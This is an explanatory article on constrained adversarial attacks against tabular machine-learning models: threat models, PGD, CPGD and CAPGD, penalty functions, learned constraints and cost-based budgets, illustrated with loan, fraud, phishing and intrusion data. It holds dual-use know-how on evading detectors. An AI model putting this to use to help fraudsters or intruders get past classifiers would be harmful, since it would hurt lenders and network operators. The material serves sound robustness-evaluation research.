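# Adversarial attacks under feature constraints, and how to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

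## What a constrained attack is and the two meanings of adaptive

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model changes an input, usually by a small amount, so that the model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Much of the early research dealt with images, where changes too faint for a person to see can make a model assign the wrong label. Models that work on tabular data have the same weakness. Tabular data are records, such as loan applications, card transactions or summaries of network traffic, whose named fields are called features. A changed record has to obey rules that mostly don't apply to photographs. The attacker can't change some fields, some accept only certain values, and some are calculated from others. These rules are called feature constraints, and a changed record that satisfies all of them is feasible. A constrained attack looks for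 adversarial examples only among feasible records.

Suppose a lender's model rejects an application. The applicant then asks for a little less money, chooses a longer term and gives a different purpose, and the model accepts. If the applicant is no more likely to repay than before, the second application is an adversarial example. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give a contrasting case in which an applicant's status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field differs, but the risk has changed, so a model is right to change its answer.

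In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tested the loan case on data from the lending platform Lending Club. They specified 94 limits on single fields, 19 fields that the attacker cannot change and 10 relations between fields, then tried to get 4,000 rejected requests accepted.

### The threat model

A threat model defines the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute without a threat model.

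In the loan case, the attacker wants to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and nobody gains from the reverse. Attackers differ more in what they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score or just a decision. Grey-box access covers the cases in between. Evaluators often assume white-box access because it covers the worst case, even though no ordinary applicant has the lender's parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works even when the parameters stay secret, a principle that cryptographers trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883.

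The attacker can change only some features, called mutable features, and must keep the total change within a perturbation budget, ε. This change is measured as a distance between the original and altered records. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single feature, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two records. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, standardises the numeric fields and sets ε at 0.1 in ℓ∞, so each numeric field can change by up to a tenth of its standard deviation.

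An attack also has a search budget, which is the number of iterations, restarts or model queries it may use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, object to capping this budget artificially. A model is not more robust just because an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker edits. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) separates the problem space, which holds the real objects (files, packets, applications), from the feature space, which holds the vectors that the model takes as input. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). For software, φ usually has no inverse, so an attack can find a vector x′ that works in the feature space but that no real program produces. A single edit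 to the real object also tends to change several features at once, including some that the attacker didn't intend to change.

Feature constraints are rules on feature values, meant to capture the conditions that real objects meet automatically. Every vector computed from a real object satisfies them, but a vector can satisfy them all and still not correspond to any object that someone could submit.

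### Projected gradient descent, and where records break it

Most gradient-based attacks descend from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test for image classifiers. It repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

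- x is the original input, y its correct label, and x^t the altered input after t steps.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed throughout.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient: for each feature, how fast the loss rises as that feature rises.
- sgn keeps only the sign of each entry (+1, −1 or 0), and α is the step size.
- S is the set of allowed changes, so x + S is the allowed region around x.
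- Π is the projection, which moves any point outside that region back to the nearest point inside it.

PGD adjusts x to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts θ to lower it. The attack starts at x or at a random point nearby and runs for a set number of steps.

Images suit this procedure well. Every pixel is a number in the same fixed range, the attacker can change any of them, and no pixel has to equal a function of the others. If S is an ℓ∞ ball, meaning that no pixel may change by more than ε, the projection is just clipping, and a small enough ε keeps the picture looking the same. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) notes that clipping is not enough for records, because they combine continuous, integer and categorical features with different ranges.

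Software often stores a category as a one-hot code, with one column per possible value, a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. A gradient step treats these columns as ordinary numbers and leaves fractions in them, so a card becomes partly Visa and partly Mastercard. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 also rules out any switch from one category to another, because a switch changes two columns by 1 each.

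Attacks that use no gradients can break feature constraints even more severely. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran HopSkipJump, an image attack that needs only the model's decisions, on 1,000 network-traffic records. It produced values as high as 247,739 in columns that allow only 0 or 1.

Constraints on fields the attacker cannot change are easy to handle. For example, a borrower chooses the loan amount and the term but cannot edit a credit bureau's files. Plain PGD changes every feature whose gradient is not zero, so setting the gradient to zero for the fixed fields leaves them unchanged.

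Computed fields are harder. In the Lending Club data the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the term T in months:

$$I = \frac{A\, r(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. PGD does not enforce this relation between the amount and the instalment, so it could lower the amount to 9,500 and raise the instalment to 340 if the gradient points that way. At the same rate and term, a loan of 9,500 has exactly one valid instalment, 315.54, so any check of the arithmetic would show that the record is false.

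In the 2021 experiments of Simonetto and colleagues, plain PGD changed a neural network's decision on 22.20% of the loan requests and on every botnet traffic record, but none of the altered inputs were valid.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test records that the model still classifies correctly under attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. Adversarial examples may still exist for those points.

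Write F(x) for all the feasible records within budget of x. A record is truly robust if the model is right on every member of F(x). An attack tries only some members, and it credits the model with a record whenever all of those fail. Every truly robust record therefore counts in the model's favour, and so does every record whose weak point the attack missed:

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy.

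The gap can be very large. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested TabNet, a neural network for tables, on botnet traffic. Its robust accuracy was 96.1% under their gradient attack, the same as its accuracy with no attack, but 0.0% under an evolutionary search with the same ε. A second network, VIME, kept 40.8% under the search, but that figure also overstated its robustness, because it fell to zero when they raised the number of search iterations to 1,000. Two other networks kept their full accuracy even then. This could mean that they are robust or that the search is poorly suited to attacking them, and the score would be the same either way.

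*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes such scores as a surrogate for the true worst-case risk and warns that a model can end up doing well on the surrogate alone. *RobustBench* (2020), a leaderboard for image classifiers, therefore lists a "best known" robust accuracy, which any later attack can lower, next to the accuracy from its standard attack suite. Guaranteeing a lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, which is often available only for networks designed with such proofs in mind.

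The inequality holds only if every record counted as a success is feasible, a condition that matters a good deal for tabular data. If impossible records count as successes, the measured figure can fall below the true one and is no longer a bound. The unconstrained HopSkipJump run by Silva and colleagues changed 81.8% of predictions, but the great majority of its records were invalid. A version that repaired the categories afterwards changed 42.9%. In their 2024 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring any invalid output as a correct classification.

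### Two meanings of "adaptive"

For years, designers tested their defences with static attacks, meaning existing attacks applied unchanged, and published loose bounds on robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to have white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

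According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defences were tested by their designers with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. The team still broke all thirteen of the recent defences it chose. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still complain of mismatched models, unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets in testing.

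This history led to a remedy, the adaptive attack in the security sense. Athalye and colleagues define it as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers modify the defence after the test, they therefore need a new attack that takes the modification into account. An attack can also be adaptive for one defence and static for the next. Tramèr and colleagues often found evaluators making the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking what had to change for the new one.

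The 2024 "Constrained Adaptive Attack" uses "adaptive" differently, to describe how its gradient attack sets its own step size. It runs the gradient attack first, then an evolutionary search on the records where that attack fails. The step-size rule comes from Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed for images. At set points in the run, the attack halves its step if too few of the recent steps have raised the loss. This helps because a badly chosen step size is a common reason for PGD to fail. But the adjustment responds only to the progress of the optimisation, so "self-tuning" is a better name for it. Simonetto and colleagues kept the settings of their attacks fixed across all experiments.

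Self-tuning cannot replace knowledge of the defence. Suppose a lender rounds every amount to the nearest thousand before passing it to the model. A tiny change in the loan amount then almost never affects the output, so the gradient for that field is zero nearly everywhere and PGD does not change that field. When the attack makes no progress, the self-tuning rule halves the step, but this does not help because the gradient is still zero. Yet an applicant who asks for 9,400 instead of 9,600 changes the model's input from 10,000 to 9,000, which may be enough to change the decision. An evaluator who knows about the rounding can make the attack work again by computing the gradient as though the rounding were absent, a technique that Athalye and colleagues developed for defences of this type. The search stage of the Constrained Adaptive Attack uses no gradients, so it might well get past the rounding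 without this knowledge, but that would be luck, and a different defence could defeat the search too.

Dyrmishi and colleagues list feasibility and "defense awareness" as separate requirements for attacks on tabular models. An attack can meet either one without the other.

Self-tuning attacks are still worth running, because any attack that succeeds shows that the defence fails. Zeng and colleagues tested several defences with the gradient part of the Constrained Adaptive Attack, extended to respect the loan data's instalment formula and fixed fields. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is higher when the model ranks bad loans above good ones. Clipping extreme input values left the score under attack at 0.105, the same as with no defence, so no stronger attack is needed to reject clipping. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the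 training data, raised the score to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's 0.308 on unaltered records. The training examples came from the same family of attack as the test, a combination that Carlini and colleagues warn is likely to overestimate robustness. The 0.316 may hold up, but of the results in that comparison, it most needs testing with an attack built against the defence.

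## Writing down what the attacker can change

Before running an attack, an evaluator has to decide which changed records count as feasible and write this down as rules a program can check. There are four kinds of rules: immutability, bounds, types and relations between features.

An immutability rule holds a field at its original value. In the Lending Club loan data, Simonetto and colleagues fixed the fields the lender controls. A bound limits the range of a single field. For the loan data, they used the lowest and highest values in the training set as bounds. This is convenient, but those values reflect what past borrowers asked for, not what the application form accepts.

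A type rule restricts a field to whole numbers, a list of categories, or 0 and 1. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) present *CaFA*, a system for attacking neural networks on tabular data, and give the example of a phishing detector with a field for whether a web page uses the "mailto" function. No page can have a value of 0.5 in that field. One-hot codes also need a type rule, which is that exactly one column must be 1.

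Relations, such as the instalment formula, constrain several fields jointly. In the phishing data of Simonetto and colleagues, a hostname cannot be longer than the URL that contains it, and a URL that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

Bounds and types usually follow from how engineers built the features, but specifying the relations between features requires knowledge of the field. In their literature review, Dyrmishi and colleagues count 14 studies in which researchers wrote the constraints by hand.

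### A grammar for rules and a penalty for each

To let one attack program handle many datasets, Simonetto and colleagues defined a small language for constraints. It builds rules, written ω, out of numeric expressions, written ψ. A rule takes one of four forms:

- a comparison of two expressions, using <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ or >
- a list, one of whose entries a feature must equal
- two smaller rules joined by "and" (∧)
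- two smaller rules joined by "or" (∨)

The simplest expressions are a constant, the value f of a feature in the changed record, and the value xᵢ of feature i in the original record. The sum, difference, product or quotient of two expressions is an expression too.

A rule can compare the changed record with the original by using xᵢ, the feature's original value. The rule f = xᵢ makes a feature immutable. In the botnet data, an attacker can open more connections but cannot undo any, so the rule is f ≥ xᵢ. The language has no "if", but "if a > 0 then b > 0" can be written as "a ≤ 0 or b > 0". It also has no exponents, so the instalment formula must be written once for each permitted loan term, with the power written as repeated multiplication and the versions joined by "or".

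A program could now label any record feasible or infeasible, but the label doesn't show which way an attack should change the record. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty function, which is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\psi_1 \le \psi_2$ | $\max(0,\ \psi_1-\psi_2)$ | Amount 42,000, limit 40,000: penalty 2,000 |
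| $\psi_1 < \psi_2$ | $\max(0,\ \psi_1-\psi_2+\tau)$ | τ is a tiny positive number, so a tie still counts as a violation |
| $\psi_1 = \psi_2$ | $\lvert\psi_1-\psi_2\rvert$ | Instalment 340, formula gives 330: penalty 10 |
| $\psi \in \{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_k\}$ | $\min_i \lvert\psi-\psi_i\rvert$ | Term 40, permitted terms 36 and 60: penalty 4 |
| $\omega_1 \wedge \omega_2$ | sum of the two penalties | Both rules must hold |
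| $\omega_1 \vee \omega_2$ | smaller of the two penalties | One rule is enough |

The other comparisons reduce to these. For ≥ and >, the two sides swap places, and ≠ becomes "less than or greater than". The penalty for a whole record is the sum of the penalties for its rules, and it is zero only when every rule holds. Attack programs still use this translation. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses it in a gradient attack, which adds the penalty to its loss, and in an evolutionary search, which has the penalty as one of its objectives.

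Take the loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, with its instalment of 332.14. Suppose an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 and leaves the instalment alone. The formula now gives 315.54, so the equality rule has a penalty of

$$\lvert 332.143 - 315.536 \rvert = 16.61.$$

Either lowering the instalment to 315.54 or returning the amount to 10,000 brings the penalty back to zero. The penalty measures how inconsistent the record is but does not determine which field should change.

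Lenders store instalments to the nearest cent. The exact instalment on the original loan is 332.1431, which is stored as 332.14, so a strict equality gives even the genuine record a penalty of 0.003. The rule therefore needs a tolerance, such as one cent.

### Putting penalties on comparable scales

Suppose the attack has also set the loan's purpose to 0.5 in the "car" column and 0.5 in the "medical" column. Each value is 0.5 away from a permitted one, so the purpose adds 1 to the penalty, bringing the total to 17.61. Cutting the instalment error by one dollar would reduce this total as much as repairing the purpose completely. If the lender stored money in cents, the same instalment error would add 1,661 to the penalty, and the purpose would hardly matter.

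Simonetto and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by assuming that every feature lies between 0 and 1. An evaluator can achieve a similar scaling by dividing each penalty by its field's range. If instalments in the data span 1,600 dollars, the error of 16.61 becomes 0.0104, and the penalty for the half-and-half purpose is now about a hundred times as large. Scaling removes the arbitrary effect of units, but it is still a choice about which violations the attack should repair first.

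The instalment formula holds in dollars and months, not between rescaled columns. A program that rescales all four fields to the range from 0 to 1 before applying the formula will reject genuine loans. It has to convert the values back and compute the error in dollars before dividing. Even a tolerance of 0.02 on the rescaled instalment would accept errors of up to 32 dollars, including the one in this record.

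Apart from such tolerances, scaling the penalties affects how well the attack searches but not which records are feasible, because a penalty of zero stays zero on any scale. Badly scaled penalties can make an attack fail where a better-balanced one would succeed, making the model look more robust than it is.

Some attacks use other formulas. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) sums the squared violations of six relations in a later version of the Lending Club data. Squaring widens any gap in scale, turning 16.61 into about 276 and 0.01 into 0.0001. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule its own weight, starting at 1. At regular intervals, the attack multiplies the weight by a fixed factor if the record still breaks the rule, up to a ceiling such as 10,000. A rule whose penalty is small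 only because of its units can then gain influence during the run, although correcting a poor starting scale still takes extra iterations.

### Learning rules from data

Sometimes nobody can list the relations between features. A network-traffic record may have hundreds of computed fields, and the people who designed them may no longer be available. Several groups have therefore tried to extract the relations from clean records.

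Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, use an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It begins with every rule it could possibly express and deletes each one that some record contradicts. Their smallest example has two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, and four candidate rules, or clauses:

- x₁ or x₂
- x₁ or not x₂
- not x₁ or x₂
- not x₁ or not x₂

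The data consist of two records. In one, both features are "no", which contradicts "x₁ or x₂", so the algorithm deletes that clause. In the other, both are "yes", which contradicts "not x₁ or not x₂", so it deletes that clause too. The two remaining clauses together require x₁ and x₂ to be equal. The algorithm needs no examples of invalid records, which datasets rarely contain.

For features with more than two values, each clause lists a set of allowed values per feature. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two network protocols, TCP and UDP, and three services that run over them. SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over either. Given one record of each valid combination, the algorithm produces two clauses: "TCP, or one of DNS and NTP" and "UDP, or one of SSH and DNS". These rule out only SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP.

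If the data did not include the record of DNS over TCP, the learner would keep the clause "UDP or SSH", because no other record contradicts it. The learned rules would then forbid DNS over TCP, even though it is valid.

The number of candidate clauses grows exponentially with the number of features, so a parameter k caps how many values each set may contain. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that the largest sets produce rules that accept only the training records. They choose k = 1, which gives the most permissive rules, because they want to model the least constrained attacker. But with k = 1 in the protocol example, the four records contradict all six candidate clauses, so no rule is left to stop an attacker from sending SSH over UDP.

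Ben-Tov and colleagues mine denial constraints, which come from database research. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two records that cannot all be true at once. One for the loan data could be

$$\neg\,(r = r' \wedge T = T' \wedge A < A' \wedge I \ge I'),$$

where the primes mark the second loan. In words, if two loans have the same rate and term, the smaller one cannot have an equal or larger instalment. Comparing the altered record (9,500 with an instalment of 332.14) with the original exposes it at once. But an instalment of 330 on the 9,500 loan is also false, and it passes the same comparison because 330 is less than 332.14. Rules of this form squeeze the instalment between those of neighbouring loans without ever computing it, so they are only as tight as the records available for comparison.

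The mining program that Ben-Tov and colleagues use lets up to 1% of the training data violate each rule, so that one malformed record cannot eliminate a useful rule. It produces far more rules than an attack can check, so Ben-Tov and colleagues keep the ones that rank best on brevity and support in the data. The November 2026 study *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* uses the same kind of mined rules, on the grounds that relations are hard to specify by hand.

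Linear relations are easier to find. Nishad and colleagues look for a vector of weights c that brings the weighted sum of a record's features close to zero for every normal record. If one column is always the sum of two others, weights of 1, −1 and −1 on those columns give zero. On test traffic from medical devices, the weighted sum averaged 0.0034 for normal records and 0.1310 for attack records. The rule separates the classes, but it is problematic as a test of validity because the attack traffic that breaks it was real. It describes normal behaviour rather than what a network can carry. It can still be the right constraint in a water-treatment plant, where operators may run such checks as a separate alarm that the attacker must also get past.

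### False rules and missing rules

A false rule forbids records that someone could really submit, so the attack has fewer options than a real attacker and the measured robust accuracy is a looser upper bound. A missing rule lets the attack use impossible records, so the measured accuracy may no longer be an upper bound at all. A learned rule set usually contains both errors. Their effects can partly cancel, and the measured accuracy alone doesn't show which is larger.

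Sheatsley and colleagues call a rule set complete if it accepts every valid record, and sound if every record it accepts is valid. False rules make a set incomplete, and missing rules make it unsound.

To check completeness, researchers usually set aside some clean records before mining and count how many the learned rules accept. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this with 1,500 records from a bank's marketing campaign. To estimate soundness, they took four rules already known for this dataset, altered clean records to break one rule at a time, and counted how often the mined rules rejected the altered records.

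| Rule set | Number of rules | Clean records accepted | Broken records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, k = 1 | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

They chose the set of 5,000 because it had the best balance of the two scores, but it still rejects more than one in ten genuine records and accepts a quarter of the deliberately broken ones. Valiant's algorithm performs very well on genuine records but detects almost none of the broken ones.

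As that last result suggests, the main weakness of testing on clean records alone is that it can't detect missing rules. Even an empty list of rules would pass, because it accepts every record. Finding missing rules takes examples of invalid records, so in practice someone has to know at least a few of the true rules already.

The check also misses some false rules. The held-out records come from the same source as the training records, so a combination of values absent from one set will often be absent from the other. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), a paper on network intrusion, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method may forbid traffic that the protocols allow but the dataset never contained. The bank data give a plainer example. One of the four "known" rules is that a student is single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of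 the records, yet nothing stops a married student of 40 from opening an account. Another, that administrative workers have a secondary education, holds for every record. Both rules only describe patterns in the data, and an attacker has good reason to look for exceptions.

A larger sample helps only a little. If 1,500 clean records all satisfy a rule, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 0.2%, but attackers don't pick their records at random. To find out whether an unusual record is possible, somebody has to try to produce one.

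Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this with 11 real phishing pages. They ran several versions of their attack, then edited the pages and addresses by hand to match the feature values each version proposed. In the best case, about 55% of the pages evaded the detector. Eleven pages are too few for a precise comparison, but adding the mined rules brought no improvement over a version that simply changed as few features as possible. The rules did not help because they caught coarse relations, such as that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link.

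### Validity is not capability

A record can be valid even if the attacker is unable to produce it. In the 2020 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues separate the constraints of the domain from those of the adversary. For example, network traffic can have a wide range of round-trip times, but an attacker does not control how long packets take to travel. Similarly, a loan application with an excellent credit history is valid, but an applicant with a poor history cannot use it.

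The constraint language can express claims about both validity and capability, which makes it easy to mix them up in one list, but they are better kept apart because they need different evidence. Clean records can contradict a false claim about validity, but they cannot test a claim about capability, which concerns the step from one record to another. For example, every clean record trivially satisfies "this field has not changed". To learn who controls a field, the evaluator has to ask whether the applicant types in its value, a credit bureau supplies it or the lender's software computes it.

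Computed fields need a third label besides mutable and immutable, because they change only as a consequence of changes to other fields. The applicant doesn't type in the instalment, for example, but marking it immutable is a mistake. If the rate and term stay the same, only one loan amount fits a given instalment, so freezing the instalment also freezes the amount, and the attack loses a field that the applicant can change. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) gives the medical example of body mass index, which has to change whenever height or weight does.

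The attacker's purpose can limit the changes as well. Someone flooding a server could evade detection by sending very little traffic, but that would not flood the server. In their 2021 experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues keep each feature within the range observed for the original class of attack. In their example, a flood's packet rate must stay between about 0.75 and 1.0 on a normalised scale. These limits come from observed data, so they can be wrong in the same way as any other learned rule.

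### Budgets in money

The distance in a perturbation budget is hard to interpret when a record mixes different kinds of field. According to Itzhakev and colleagues, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are meaningful only if all the features are numeric and share a common scale. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide each numeric change by the range of its field and allow at most one thirtieth. If loans in the data span 39,000 dollars, the amount can change by at most 1,300 dollars. They also try to keep the number of changed fields small. Dividing by the range makes the fields comparable, but a change of one thirtieth may be easy for an attacker to make in one field and hard in another.

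Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring the attacker's expense directly. In their example, a fraudster submits a 200-dollar transaction from an Android phone. Whether a switch to an iPhone is a "small" change has no clear answer, but it certainly costs something. They define a cost function c(x, x′), which is zero only if nothing changes, and let the attacker use any feasible record that costs no more than a budget ε:

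$$c(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

Costs need not be symmetric, so raising a value can have a higher cost than lowering it. In their experiments, the total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes.

A single budget still treats all targets alike. A fraudster would spend more to get a transaction of 2,000 dollars past the detector than one of 200. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if this reaches some margin τ:

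$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau.$$

If evasion costs 300 dollars, the larger transaction yields a profit of 1,700 and the smaller one a loss of 100. A fixed budget of 200 would miss the profitable attack, while a fixed budget of 500 would count both, even though no rational fraudster would attempt the smaller one. If the changes don't affect the gain, the utility rule is the same as giving each record its own budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ.

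The choice of attacker affects which defences look good. Kireev and colleagues trained models against attackers with a fixed cost budget and then tested them against attackers who sought profit. On home-loan data, the trained models did little better than an undefended model, and in some settings the attacker's profit rose. Training against profit-seeking attackers protected better against them and also helped against attackers with a fixed budget.

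The costs are hard to estimate because fraudsters don't disclose what they spend, but the defender needs only a lower bound. A model that withstands attackers who pay 10 dollars for a change also withstands attackers with the same budget who pay 50. Overestimating the cost is the dangerous error, because it excludes attacks that fraudsters can afford.

Two of their simplifications need attention for the loan record. Their experiments avoid fields that depend on each other and add up a cost for each changed field. For a loan of 9,500, that method would add one cost for the amount and another for the instalment, although the applicant made only one change. The cost should apply to the action, not to every column that changes with it. Their main experiments also assume that the attacker's gain is constant, but an applicant who asks for 500 less receives 500 less. They report that dropping this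 assumption made little difference to their results, but a lender could hardly ignore the difference in gain.

### Conditions on the real object

These rules all apply to feature vectors, but an attacker has to submit a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things an evaluator should specify for attacks on such objects.

- **Available transformations:** the edits the attacker can make. In their own attack on an Android malware detector, they only add code, taken from harmless apps, so as not to damage the malicious part.
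- **Preserved semantics:** what must stay the same, with tests to check it. Malware has to remain malicious.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object would look genuine to a person who inspected it. This often needs human judges.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives any cleaning before the model sees the input. A program that strips unused permissions from an app would undo an attack that relies on adding them.

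Each of these has a counterpart in the loan case. The applicant can edit the form, but the altered application must still be for a loan they want, and it may have to convince a loan officer. If the lender's software recalculates every instalment, a false instalment never reaches the model, even if it would have changed the decision.

Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for the unintended changes that come with an edit, such as the supporting code a transplanted function needs to run. These changes don't follow the gradient, so they may help or spoil the attack.

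Two theorems in their paper connect the feature vectors to the real objects. The first shows that a real object can defeat the model only if some feature vector that satisfies the feature constraints also defeats it. The second shows that a real attack exists if there is such a vector and the attacker knows a valid edit for every permitted change of features. Images come close to meeting the second theorem's conditions, because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but software does not.

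A successful attack on feature vectors is therefore evidence of a weakness, but it becomes a real attack only when someone finds the edits that produce the vector. Conversely, a proof that no feasible vector defeats the model would also rule out real attacks, as long as every real object satisfies the written constraints. A single false rule breaks that guarantee, because it may exclude an object that defeats the model. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the attacker can confine the search to the features whose edits are known, if only some are. For a loan, the attacker would start from the fields on the application form and let the lender's formulas compute the remaining features.

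## Generating adversarial records that satisfy the constraints

Once a program can check the rules, an attack can search for a feasible record that the model gets wrong. Most attacks on tabular models use either gradients or evolutionary search. A gradient attack improves a single record step by step, following the slope of the model's loss. An evolutionary attack makes random changes to many copies of the record and keeps the most promising ones. Gradient attacks are far quicker, but they need a model with useful gradients, whereas an evolutionary attack needs only the model's scores.

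### Subtracting the penalties from the loss

Simonetto and colleagues introduced CPGD, short for constrained projected gradient descent, in 2021 alongside their constraint language. Plain PGD changes a record to raise the loss L. CPGD raises a different quantity,

$$L'(x) = L(\theta, x, y) - \sum_i p_i(x),$$

where pᵢ(x) is the penalty for rule i. L′ is high when the model is badly wrong about a record and the record breaks no rules.

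Suppose the loan's amount has fallen from 10,000 to 9,500 while its instalment is still 332.14. With the rate and term fixed, the penalty on the instalment I and amount A is |I − 0.03321A|. Gradient descent on this penalty lowers the instalment and raises the amount. If a smaller amount makes the model accept the loan, the attack's loss pushes the amount down while the penalty pushes it back up. The attack can then stall, or end on a record that the model accepts but that breaks the rule.

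Equations cause a second difficulty. This penalty has the same slope for large and small errors, so the gradient doesn't shrink near the target. If the instalment is 3 dollars too high and each step moves it by 5, it alternates between 2 dollars too low and 3 dollars too high.

CPGD therefore adds a repair step. It takes gradients only of convex penalties, which have no separate dips where a descent could get stuck. A formula that multiplies several changing fields together usually isn't convex, and for such rules the repair step, R, overwrites a field with the correct value. One iteration is

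$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(R(x^t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L'(x^t)))\big).$$

The attack takes a gradient step, repairs the result and then projects it back into the perturbation budget.

On the Lending Club data, CPGD found records that met the rules and the budget for 61.68% of the rejected requests, and records that changed the network's decision for 22.03%. It found records that did both for only 9.85%. Doubling the number of iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised this to only 10.75%.

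### Self-tuning steps and repeated repairs

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues rebuilt the attack as CAPGD, or constrained adaptive PGD. It is self-tuning, and the only setting left to the user is the number of iterations. It works like this:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, take one gradient step from the starting record and project the result into the budget.
2. Take a gradient step from the current record, project it and call the result z.
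3. Combine this proposal with the previous move, giving them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and project again.
4. Repair the record. Wherever a rule sets a feature equal to a formula, compute the formula from the other features and overwrite the feature.
5. If L′ is higher than for any earlier record, save this one.
6. At certain checkpoints, halve η if progress has been poor.
7. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out, then output the saved record.

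In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$z = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\nabla L'(x^t)\big),$$

$$x^{t+1} = R\Big(\Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big)\Big).$$

Attacks with an ℓ2 budget usually scale the gradient to length 1. The first step then has length 2ε, enough to cross the permitted region. The attack takes long steps first to explore, then shorter ones to refine its result.

The 0.25 term is called momentum, and it smooths the path. Suppose the loan amount was 9,800 and is now 9,680, and the gradient step would take it to 9,480. The new amount is 9,680 − 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 120 = 9,500. The gradient has also moved the instalment, perhaps to 325. The repair step replaces that figure with 315.54, which the formula gives for 9,500 at 1% a month over 36 months. The amount and instalment now agree, which the penalty alone might never have achieved.

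The attack halves η at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised L′, or if η was not halved at the previous checkpoint and the best L′ has not improved since then. The experiments used ten iterations, with checkpoints at iterations 3 and 5 and at every iteration after that. With so few steps between checkpoints, a single step that fails to raise L′ is enough to halve η.

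In the main text of the CAPGD paper, the momentum formula has the new record on both sides, and the sentence about the first condition for halving the step size states that condition backwards. A reimplementation should instead use the momentum term from the appendix pseudocode and the halving condition from the displayed inequality.

CAPGD runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. The original record is valid, but a run that starts there may enter a region of invalid records and never leave it. The random start makes the attack less likely to fail this way.

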